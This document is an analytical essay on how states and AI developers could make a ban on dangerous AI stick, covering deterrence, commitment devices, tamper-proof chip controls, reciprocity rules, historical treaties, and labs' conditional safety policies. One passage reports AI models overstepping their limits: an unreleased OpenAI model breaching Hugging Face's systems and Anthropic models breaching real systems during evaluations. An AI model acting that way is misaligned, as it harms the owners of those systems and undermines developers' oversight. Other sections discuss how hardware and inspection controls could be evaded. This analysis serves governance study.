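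The same work notes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that states will keep this ability, because attacks on data centres cannot stop the progress in algorithms and chips that makes large clusters less necessary. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI but probably not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, which would help as long as frontier projects need large ones, though less so against automated AI research hidden among a company's ordinary work.

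The trigger for sabotage is also unclear, because an "aggressive bid for dominance" may look like ordinary commercial progress to the state making it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if each state's leaders already expect rivals to regard AI beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or decisive, and to act on that belief. A government that does not expect this may keep developing its AI until a rival attacks.

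Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states communicate in advance which steps would bring which response. But they count defining these thresholds among AI's "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have ambiguous requirements. A capability ban could make this easier, since its members would already have agreed on what counts as a breach.

The most serious objection is that punishment could escalate. AI may help developers find and fix weaknesses in their own security, and states will probably protect their most important projects more closely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, only the threat of missile attacks will remain. A government might then risk nuclear war by bombing a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last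 resort and recommend building AI infrastructure far from cities. That would reduce deaths, but the attacked state would still have to decide how to respond to a strike on its territory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say which danger is greater. Deterrence might buy time for an agreement, or it might create so much hostility that agreement becomes impossible. A ban with inspections would reduce some of these dangers by giving each side better information about the other's projects, but each side could also use that information to target attacks more precisely if the ban failed.

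### Syria and the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention clearly forbids members to possess or use chemical weapons, and it has inspectors, but its own penalties are mild. Members can suspend a violator's rights within the organisation, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the United Nations.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of force. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syrian government targets. Russia and the United States then negotiated an alternative, and Syria joined the convention in September. The Security Council decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and military action, if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes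 of chemical agents and precursors, and by January 2016 international inspectors had confirmed their destruction.

The attacks continued. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, found the Syrian government responsible for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. The OPCW later attributed further attacks to the government, including one in Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people, but Syria denied carrying out any of them.

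The Security Council did not carry out its threat. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and later that year Russia blocked the renewal of the joint investigation. Syria was Russia's ally, and Russia had more to lose from punishing it than from leaving the breach unpunished. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and joined Britain and France in striking three sites after the Douma attack. Western governments also imposed sanctions. The OPCW suspended Syria's right to vote in April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attack attributed to its government.

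These responses harmed the Syrian government much less than losing the civil war would have, and it believed it was fighting for its survival. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government was winning and had less use for them. The 2013 threat achieved more because it came with a specific demand and a way to avoid the bombing. It also led to the removal of most of the weapons, which no veto could reverse. Chlorine was harder to take away because Syria, like other countries, needed it to treat drinking water.

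## Commitment devices

The penalties that Syria largely escaped depended on what other governments decided after the breach. A party can reduce that dependence by arranging in advance for a breach to leave it worse off or be impossible. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) describes three kinds of commitment device. A party can give up the option of turning back, like a driver going too fast to stop. It can hand the decision to someone with a reason to follow through. Or it can attach a penalty to breaking its word, which must exceed what it would gain by doing so.

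A commitment device changes what a developer will want to do, or what it can do. A promise or a threat alone does neither. An American developer might promise not to build self-improving AI, or threaten to build it if its Chinese rival does, but it may not want to follow through when the time comes.

Schelling uses "promise" more narrowly, for a commitment that the other side can enforce or release. Suppose each developer deposits $10 billion that the other may claim after a breach. If both later decide that racing is more profitable than restraint, they can release each other. A ban meant to protect everybody therefore needs someone other than the two developers to hold the money.

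### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, which means arranging to be worse off if they go back on their word. Or they can sink costs, which means giving up something now that they won't get back whatever they do later. A developer ties its hands by signing contracts that require it to refund its customers if it builds the banned system. It sinks costs by spending $1 billion on a testing facility. The facility suggests that the developer takes the ban seriously, but it doesn't make a later breach more expensive, because the money is gone either way.

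In Fearon's model of international crises, leaders can show resolve by spending money up front or by tying their hands, which means making it harder to back down later. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military actions both use up money and tie leaders' hands. Letting foreign inspectors live at a data centre probably does the same, because preparing the site costs money immediately and expelling the inspectors later would alert everyone.

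Neither method may be enough if AI could bring a decisive advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This promise concerns use, but two of the problems they describe also apply to a ban. A loss that looks large today may be trivial to a state that has gained powerful AI, so an aggressive state could accept the loss, wait and then break its word. A government's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because dominance becomes achievable. A rival also can't count on American voters to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seems to benefit those voters. Patell and Guest therefore also examine "foreclosure guarantees", measures that make the feared act very difficult or impossible.

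### Devices for companies

The simplest device is a bond that a developer forfeits if it is caught breaking the ban. If a breach is worth $20 billion to the developer and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, the bond must exceed $40 billion to deter it, and few companies could set aside that much.

Whoever holds the bond can agree to return it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can defeat this tactic by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A developer could similarly offer the holder $5 billion to release the bond. The holder would then have to choose between $5 billion and nothing, since the developer will not break the ban while the bond is in place. The release would cost the developer only a quarter of its gain. Schelling's remedy is to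 bet with many people, so that buying them all off costs too much.

A developer could spread its commitment across thousands of customers by giving each the right to cancel and reclaim their fees if it broke the ban. It could not easily negotiate with all of them, but it might not need to, because many would waive the right in return for access to a better model. An insurer that may cancel the developer's cover after a breach is likely to be firmer than customers. Schelling observes that a car insurer can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The developer could still find another insurer at a higher premium or, unless the law required cover, go without.

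Liability works through the courts. Schelling points out that the right to be sued is useful to a company because it gives others a reason to rely on the company's promises. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that legislation settle in advance who is liable when AI is misused or fails to follow its developers' intentions, and that governments support a market for AI insurance. A legislature could undo this liability by granting immunity, but it would have to do so in public, whereas an injured party could settle more quietly. Since no company can pay more than it owns, liability deters least when the possible harm is greatest. It would also come too late to enforce a ban unless the law made breaching the ban an offence even when no one was hurt.

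An outside party could have the power to stop a training run, for instance by holding one of two digital keys needed to continue it. Developers have mostly kept this decision to themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 developers, before some companies loosened theirs, and found that most lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development if safety measures proved insufficient. The four best scored only 50 per cent on this point. A developer could get round an outside key holder by moving the work to other chips, though this would cause some delay and expense. A developer that chose and paid the key holder could also replace it. A better key holder would be one that would lose by giving in to the developer, such as a cloud company whose own permit depends on enforcing the ban.

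To withdraw an ordinary licence, officials have to confront a powerful company. If a licence for large training runs expires every six months, the company loses its permission unless it can persuade officials to renew it. The government can defeat the purpose of the expiry date by renewing licences automatically, which is easy unless the law requires it to publish an inspection report first.

A government that wanted its own developer to win could weaken nearly all of these devices. It could renew the licence, grant the immunity or order the key holder to cooperate. The devices can help a government bind its companies, but they give a rival government little assurance.

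### Devices for states

A government can bind itself through its own laws, and how firmly they bind it depends on who can change them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that President Trump's Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements in January 2025. A president can revoke such orders without Congress, but repealing an act of Congress would require a majority in both chambers, and the debate would give other states some warning.

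Policy can also change within a single administration. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised volatile American decisions about who may use that model. Chinese legislation would probably reassure Washington even less, because the Communist Party controls the legislature. Neither government is likely to accept the other's domestic law as sufficient.

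Physical arrangements depend less on trust. Schelling notes that two countries wanting to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. For AI, the parties could place their most advanced chips at sites they guard jointly. The host government could still seize a site with troops, but everyone would know at once.

The location of the sites matters. If the United States and China each hosted half of the other's chips, either could replace the chips it lost abroad by seizing those on its own soil. This exchange of hostages, an old commitment device that Schelling discusses, would then deter neither state. A neutral host would reduce this problem, as would chips that stopped working when moved.

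### Chips that enforce the rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices, called flexHEGs, that would build the commitment into the chips. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor. It can sign a record of the work so that others can check it, and encrypt the record so that only the intended recipient can read it. Its software can also enforce rules, such as a block on any training run above an agreed amount of compute unless the model has passed certain safety checks. If someone opens the enclosure, the device is supposed to disable itself.

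The parties could configure the chips to accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large majority of them, had signed the update with their digital keys. No state could then lift the rules on its own chips unilaterally. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor needs a reliable clock to enforce rules that depend on time, and its own protection against an attacker who gets through the enclosure.

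The rival blocs would also have to trust whoever made the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also propose that inspectors examine one finished device in every thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need only one to steal a powerful model.

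In 2025 flexHEGs were still a proposal. Open-source security chips and commercial tamper protection already existed, but Aarne and Petrie thought commercial designs would often not be secure enough for rival states. Baker and colleagues, who class flexHEGs as a kind of network tap, wrote in July 2025 that many verification technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

Even perfect hardware could enforce only rules that a computer can check. Aarne and Petrie point out that whether a computation is malicious often depends on what people later do with the result. A limit on training compute is fairly easy to express in software. A rule that stops a company from using a permitted model to design its successor is much harder to write, because the computation involved may look the same as serving customers.

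### Would reporting be more stable than blocking?

FlexHEGs could either only report what the chips have done or also block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based on reporting alone would probably be more stable.

If the chips only report, a state that discovers a breach can start racing immediately, so the first defector's chance of winning stays close to one half. If the chips also block, a state that has secretly found a way round the controls gets a longer lead, because its rival's chips remain locked. That state might even veto the update that would unlock them. In their payoff model, defecting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 74 per cent. Cooperating has a payoff of 1, while defecting has a payoff of 0.74 with a 55 per cent chance of winning and 1.22 with a 90 per cent chance.

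This argument depends on fast detection. Aarne and Petrie accept that an agreement based on reporting would become unstable and dangerous if a state could win before the others responded. They find such a win implausible because reports would arrive in nearly real time, so the state might have only hours to act. But only registered chips send reports. A state using hidden chips, or quietly using a finished model for research, might have months.

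The two sides also start out equal in the model. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would get 1.08 by racing, so it would refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions, which in this example would have to make the agreement at least 8 per cent more valuable to the leader. The leader would also join without concessions if the risk of catastrophe were about 17 per cent, instead of the 10 per cent they assume.

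Their comparison is also somewhat unfair to blocking, because it considers a state that has already defeated the controls. A state still looking for a way round them may fail and get caught. Suppose that failure restarts the race on equal terms, which is worth 0.675 to each side, and that success brings a 90 per cent chance of winning. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. If failed attempts go unnoticed, however, a state loses almost nothing by trying repeatedly.

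One of their formulas is wrong. They write that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. Under their own condition for stability, the threshold is 1 minus that fraction. If winning is worth 3, the risk has to exceed 67 per cent, not 33. The mistake does not affect the 74 per cent figure, but it makes an agreement look too secure when the parties value winning highly.

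An agreement that relies on reporting alone is more stable than one that blocks forbidden work, but it could also be more dangerous if it failed. Each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips and could turn all of them to forbidden work overnight. Fear of the resulting race may discourage defection, but if it didn't, blocking would slow the collapse.

### Leaving the agreement

A party may also leave a ban openly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it needs nobody's approval.

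North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In December 2002 it expelled the international inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its exit, claiming that only one day of the original notice period remained. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea already had a reactor that the treaty had allowed it to run under inspection, and spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until that year.

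A member of an AI ban could likewise buy chips, build data centres and train staff legally, then leave and use them to build the forbidden system. If it began a 100-day training run on the day its notice expired, the other members would have about 190 days from the announcement to respond. They could cut off rented computing power in that time, but they probably couldn't stop a well-supplied state.

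Negotiators could close some of these gaps by requiring a suspended notice to start again from the beginning and by giving inspectors the right to stay until it expired. Locked chips would be a stronger commitment, because they would stay locked after their owner left the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could then escape only gradually, by producing unrestricted chips, and that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

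### When a device is too rigid

The more firmly a device binds, the fewer governments may accept it. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states prefer flexible commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. This disputes the common view that states tie their hands to make commitments credible. His evidence applies only partly to a ban, which obliges a state to hold back rather than to fight. But a government that fears falling permanently behind would probably want an exit just as much.

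The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to both sides of this dispute. Of its roughly 190 members, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so an exit clause does not necessarily lead many members to leave. But most members had no nuclear weapons programme to give up, and the clause failed to restrain North Korea, the case where it mattered most.

A rigid device could also preserve a mistake. A compute limit built into chips today would become too loose as algorithms improved, and a single party could veto a stricter one. Aarne and Petrie consider rules that expire unless the parties renew them. But if all chips stopped working when negotiations failed, any party could extract concessions by refusing to sign. Letting one party extend the old rules would prevent this, but a state might then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of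 its own data centres.

Another of their options is a ratchet, which allows the rules only to become more permissive. It would protect users from abusive new restrictions, and governments might accept very strict rules after a major accident if they expected the rules to loosen later. But the rules could not be tightened in response to an unforeseen danger.

Short commitments may be the best compromise. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes. Two governments that would refuse a permanent lock on their chips might accept a temporary one, as long as it lasted longer than the time needed to discover a breach and respond. If inspectors needed nine months to discover a breach and governments needed three more to respond, the lock would have to last more than a year.

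## Reciprocity and conditional promises

A developer that binds itself alone may fall behind. A conditional promise reduces this risk because the developer has to hold back only if the others it names do too. For example, an American developer might promise not to build self-improving AI as long as its Chinese rival doesn't, or to stop as soon as its rival agrees to stop.

### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a simple rule for making restraint conditional. A party cooperates in the first round and then copies the other party's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested it in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier table. Tit-for-tat won the tournament against 14 other programs. Axelrod published the results and then held a second tournament with 62 entries,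 which tit-for-tat also won.

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it won Axelrod's tournaments because it reached mutual restraint with many different programs, while more aggressive ones lost points fighting each other. Axelrod noted that it never cheats first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other side complies, and is easy to understand. The grim trigger, by contrast, permanently stops cooperating after a single violation.

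How forgiving a rule should be depends on the opponents. Axelrod found that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two breaches in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, and it came 24th because some programs exploited its delay in retaliating.

### When an accident looks like a breach

Tit-for-tat works badly when parties misread each other. Suppose both developers follow it and comply, but the Chinese one wrongly concludes that the American one cheated in March. It races in April. In May the American developer races in response, while the Chinese one complies because the American one complied in April. They then take turns racing, and each averages 2.5 units a month instead of 3. A second mistake may leave both racing. If mistakes keep occurring at random, the long-run average is only 2.25, however rare they are.

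AI developers have already had accidents that a rival could misread. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government might have struggled to tell the accident from an attack. Under a ban on offensive cyber capability, the accident would also be evidence that the developer had broken the ban, because the model had the banned capability.

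One remedy is to overlook some apparent breaches at random, a rule called generous tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above, a developer that cheats once and then complies gains 2 units, but loses 3 in the next period if the other retaliates. Ignoring discounting, the parties can therefore overlook up to a third of breaches without making cheating profitable. At that rate, a mistaken accusation leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series. This rule suits only minor breaches, because it would be reckless to overlook one that could bring a decisive lead.

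Another remedy, contrite tit-for-tat, requires a party that broke the rule by accident to accept one retaliation without answering it. This suits cases where a model escapes, provided its developer quickly admits what happened. The incident hotline with China that Amodei welcomed could carry such admissions. Contrition does not help when a party is punished for a breach it did not commit, since that party will see the retaliation as the first breach.

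### Small steps that invite a response

Tit-for-tat starts with cooperation, which a distrustful party may not dare to offer. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a small step, carries it out on schedule, and invites but does not require a comparable response. The rival must be able to verify the step, and the government must still be able to defend itself if the rival does nothing. If the rival responds, the government takes a larger step next. If the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates in proportion and then resumes its offers.

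Anthropic's November 2026 measures partly fit this description. Besides its 14-day waiting period, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These steps are public and limited, and Anthropic took them without waiting for its rivals. But outsiders cannot easily check when training begins. Under Osgood's method, Anthropic would also suggest a response, such as a six-week delay at OpenAI, and follow it with a larger step of its own.

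Amodei expects rivals to respond partly because they compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. Amodei concedes that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

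### Promises that take effect together

An assurance contract removes the risk of going first. Each party promises restraint, but the promise takes effect only when enough others have signed, much as a crowdfunding site collects pledges only if they reach a target. American laboratories and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

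Suppose five developers are considering a pause. Each one that pauses gives up 3 units of profit but adds safety worth 1 unit to each of the five, including itself.

| Developers that pause | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

A developer is 2 units better off if it continues than if it pauses, whatever the others do. Without an agreement, all five continue and each gets 0, although each would get 2 if all paused.

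Now suppose the five developers draw up a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. A developer that signs no longer risks pausing alone and getting −2. If any of the others refuses, nobody has to pause and the developer gets 0, as it would have without signing. If the other four sign, signing raises its payoff from 0 to 2.

But this threshold also lets one holdout block the agreement. Suppose the fifth developer thinks the danger is half as great, so that each pause is worth only 0.5 to it. A pause by all five would leave it with −0.5, so it refuses, and the other four each lose the 2 units they would have gained. They could pay it slightly more than 0.5 to sign, but its signature is worth 8 units to them in total, so it may demand much more.

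If the threshold is four, the others can pause without the holdout and get 1 each. But each developer would then rather be the one left out, because that developer gets 4 if it values safety as the others do. If two developers hold out for that position, the pause fails. A threshold of three would be pointless, because three developers that pause get nothing.

The contract also does not prevent cheating once it is in force. A developer that secretly resumes gets 4 instead of 2 until the others find out and the contract lapses. With these payoffs, developers must be as patient to keep complying as in the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same detection lag.

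Treaties use similar thresholds. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. A single small country could not block it, and it bound no one until the countries responsible for most consumption had joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only if 44 named states ratify it, so each of them has a veto. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. It was still not in force when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

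Even a well-chosen threshold works only for developers that would want a pause if everyone joined. A universal pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but he also rejects a pause because AI has great benefits and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is in deadlock on this question, meaning it prefers no pause even to a universal one, and an assurance contract would not change its mind.

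### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop but might resume if the others continued. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they were about to begin. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer.

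The Soviet Union had resumed testing by then and carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Under strict tit-for-tat, the United States would have tested in return. Eisenhower said the Soviet tests had released him from his offer but that he would refrain from testing for the time being, and the Soviet Union then stopped testing.

In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. Eisenhower let the American pledge expire at the end of that year and promised only to give notice before testing. The moratorium therefore continued for its last 20 months without an American promise not to test.

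Restraint was fairly easy at first, because all three countries had tested heavily in 1958 and had results to study. Other governments would have quickly detected a test in the atmosphere, and public fear of radioactive fallout discouraged each country from resuming first. Underground tests were easier to hide, but the Soviet Union did not conduct its first until October 1961. Neither side had a clear rule for whether very small experiments counted as tests. The Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out some whose nuclear reactions released less energy than a pound of TNT, and the American government did not count them as weapons tests.

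France had made no promise to stop testing, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union treated the French tests as Western ones, although the United States did not control them. Relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and again during the Berlin crisis of 1961. On 30 August 1961, after months of secret preparation, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

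Each side could see the other's explosions but not its preparations. Developers complying with a pause could likewise stockpile chips and plan their next training run unseen. A conditional promise would therefore be safer if it required notice before anyone resumed and let inspectors look for signs of preparation. It should also specify whose violations would release the parties from the promise, so that none of them can use an outsider's actions as an excuse to resume.

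President Kennedy said in 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. But in June 1963 he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, a step much like those Osgood recommended. Other governments could check that he was keeping this promise without inspectors. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning all but underground tests.

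### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have also made their safety promises conditional. In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, but the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

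In its new policy, Anthropic promises delays in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it promises to "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it can.

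Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. The second promise works like the five-developer contract with a threshold of five, because a single careless competitor keeps it from taking effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, retains both promises. It adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which Anthropic says it was already free to do. The definition of "highly capable" changed more. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress must have doubled in a way plausibly due to automated research. AI help that only offsets a slowdown from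 other causes does not meet the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define, but it has revised the trigger for its promises twice in less than five months.

OpenAI made its policy conditional earlier, in April 2025, when it announced that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", then "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, so the clause may change.

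Supporters can argue that such clauses avoid a pointless sacrifice. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive defended the new policy by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

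The opposing argument is that the clauses let the least careful developer set everyone's standard. Suppose five developers' safeguards rate 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3 out of 10, and each of the first four may go as low as one point above the weakest. All four could drop to 4 without breaking their policies. If the weakest later fell to 2, they could drop to 3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit such a decline, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* leaves decisions on safeguards to its leadership, overseen by a committee of its own board.

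OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic postponed its next model in November, both without waiting for their rivals. The clauses have therefore not caused a simple race to the bottom. But a company under greater commercial pressure could use them to justify weaker safeguards, and its rivals could then do the same.

### What a reciprocal clause would need

Three additions would make these clauses more likely to produce reciprocity. The first is a trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a named rival's release of a model that failed an agreed test, rather than a vague standard like "comparable safeguards". A trigger based on releases would still miss models that a rival uses only internally.

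The second is an independent judge. Anthropic uses its own "best efforts" to assess its competitors, and its board can change the policy. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could decide whether the rival had lowered its safeguards or only had an accident.

The third is a duty to restore safeguards. OpenAI has announced conditions for lowering its requirements, but they do not oblige it to raise them again. A better clause might allow a company to relax only the safeguard its rival had dropped, and only after 30 days' notice, which would give the rival time to correct a mistake. The clause would also require the company to restore that safeguard within 30 days of the rival doing so. In the example above, if the weakest developer improved from 3 to 8, the others would have to raise their safeguards too.

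Even using this clause would be a poor way to punish a rival, because weaker safeguards endanger the public as well as the rival. A company could instead keep its own safeguards and retaliate by withholding shared research or access to its models.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more cooperative response, described in Lawfare. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers are told, so that they can pause similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met defined safety thresholds. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme raises little concern under American antitrust law, because competitors have made no agreement. The legal risk depends on how firmly developers commit to one another to pause.

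## Leaders, followers and outsiders

Conditional promises may help two developers keep a ban, but the developers must first agree on its terms. The American developer, which is ahead, and the Chinese developer, which is behind, may both prefer a ban to an unrestrained race but want different terms. A third developer that has not signed the agreement may also build the banned system.

### Bargaining before enforcement

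In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states that want to cooperate nearly always have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them. The earlier games leave out this bargaining because each has only one form of mutual restraint.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and there is no agreement until one does. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms.

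Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, as in the earlier calculations, but it also makes each state bargain harder. A patient state gains more from terms that will favour it for decades, and it loses less by waiting another year to get them. Suppose an agreement produces a benefit of 1 unit a year for the two states to divide. Let *D* be the difference between what a state gets under its favourite terms and under its rival's, *c*₁ and *c*₂ the yearly losses of the two states while they have no agreement, and *r* the yearly discount rate, which is lower for more patient states. If neither state concedes at once, the average wait in years is

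*D* / [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)]

With *D* = 1 and losses of 5 each, the wait averages one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent, two years at 5 per cent and five years at 2 per cent.

The states also settle sooner when the agreement's benefits will last only a short time, because they have less to win by holding out. A two-year ban on self-improving AI should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, though the parties would have to bargain again over each renewal.

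Real negotiators can usually compromise, unlike Fearon's two states. If each side also knew exactly what the other would accept, they might agree immediately, but each has a reason to hide this. Fearon notes that a state may hold out to convince the other that cooperation would be a heavy burden and that it needs better terms. A government that fears a disaster also loses more by waiting, so it is likely to concede first. It may therefore hide how worried it is, and two governments with the same fear may not discover that they share it.

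The side that bargains best may get an agreement that does not last. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 3 units to each developer. Suppose the leader negotiates terms that give it 4 units and the follower 2. With a six-month detection lag, the follower keeps to the ban only if it values a payoff a year away at 56 per cent or more of the same payoff today, compared with 25 per cent under the equal terms. The leader may do better with less favourable terms that the follower has more reason to keep.

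### Who gains from a freeze

Suppose the American developer is six months ahead of the follower and, without a ban, both would continue at their present pace. The table shows where each would be after two years under different rules, measured in months of progress at that pace from the follower's present level.

| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 30 | 24 | 6 |
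| Each stops where it is today | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ceiling 12 months above the leader's present level | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Both advance at half speed | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The ceiling and the slowdown leave the leader at the same level, but the follower catches up only under the ceiling. The slowdown doubles the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, from six months to a year. A freeze that stops everyone at their own present level keeps the follower behind for as long as it lasts. If the freeze stopped everyone at the leader's level instead, the follower could catch up in six months.

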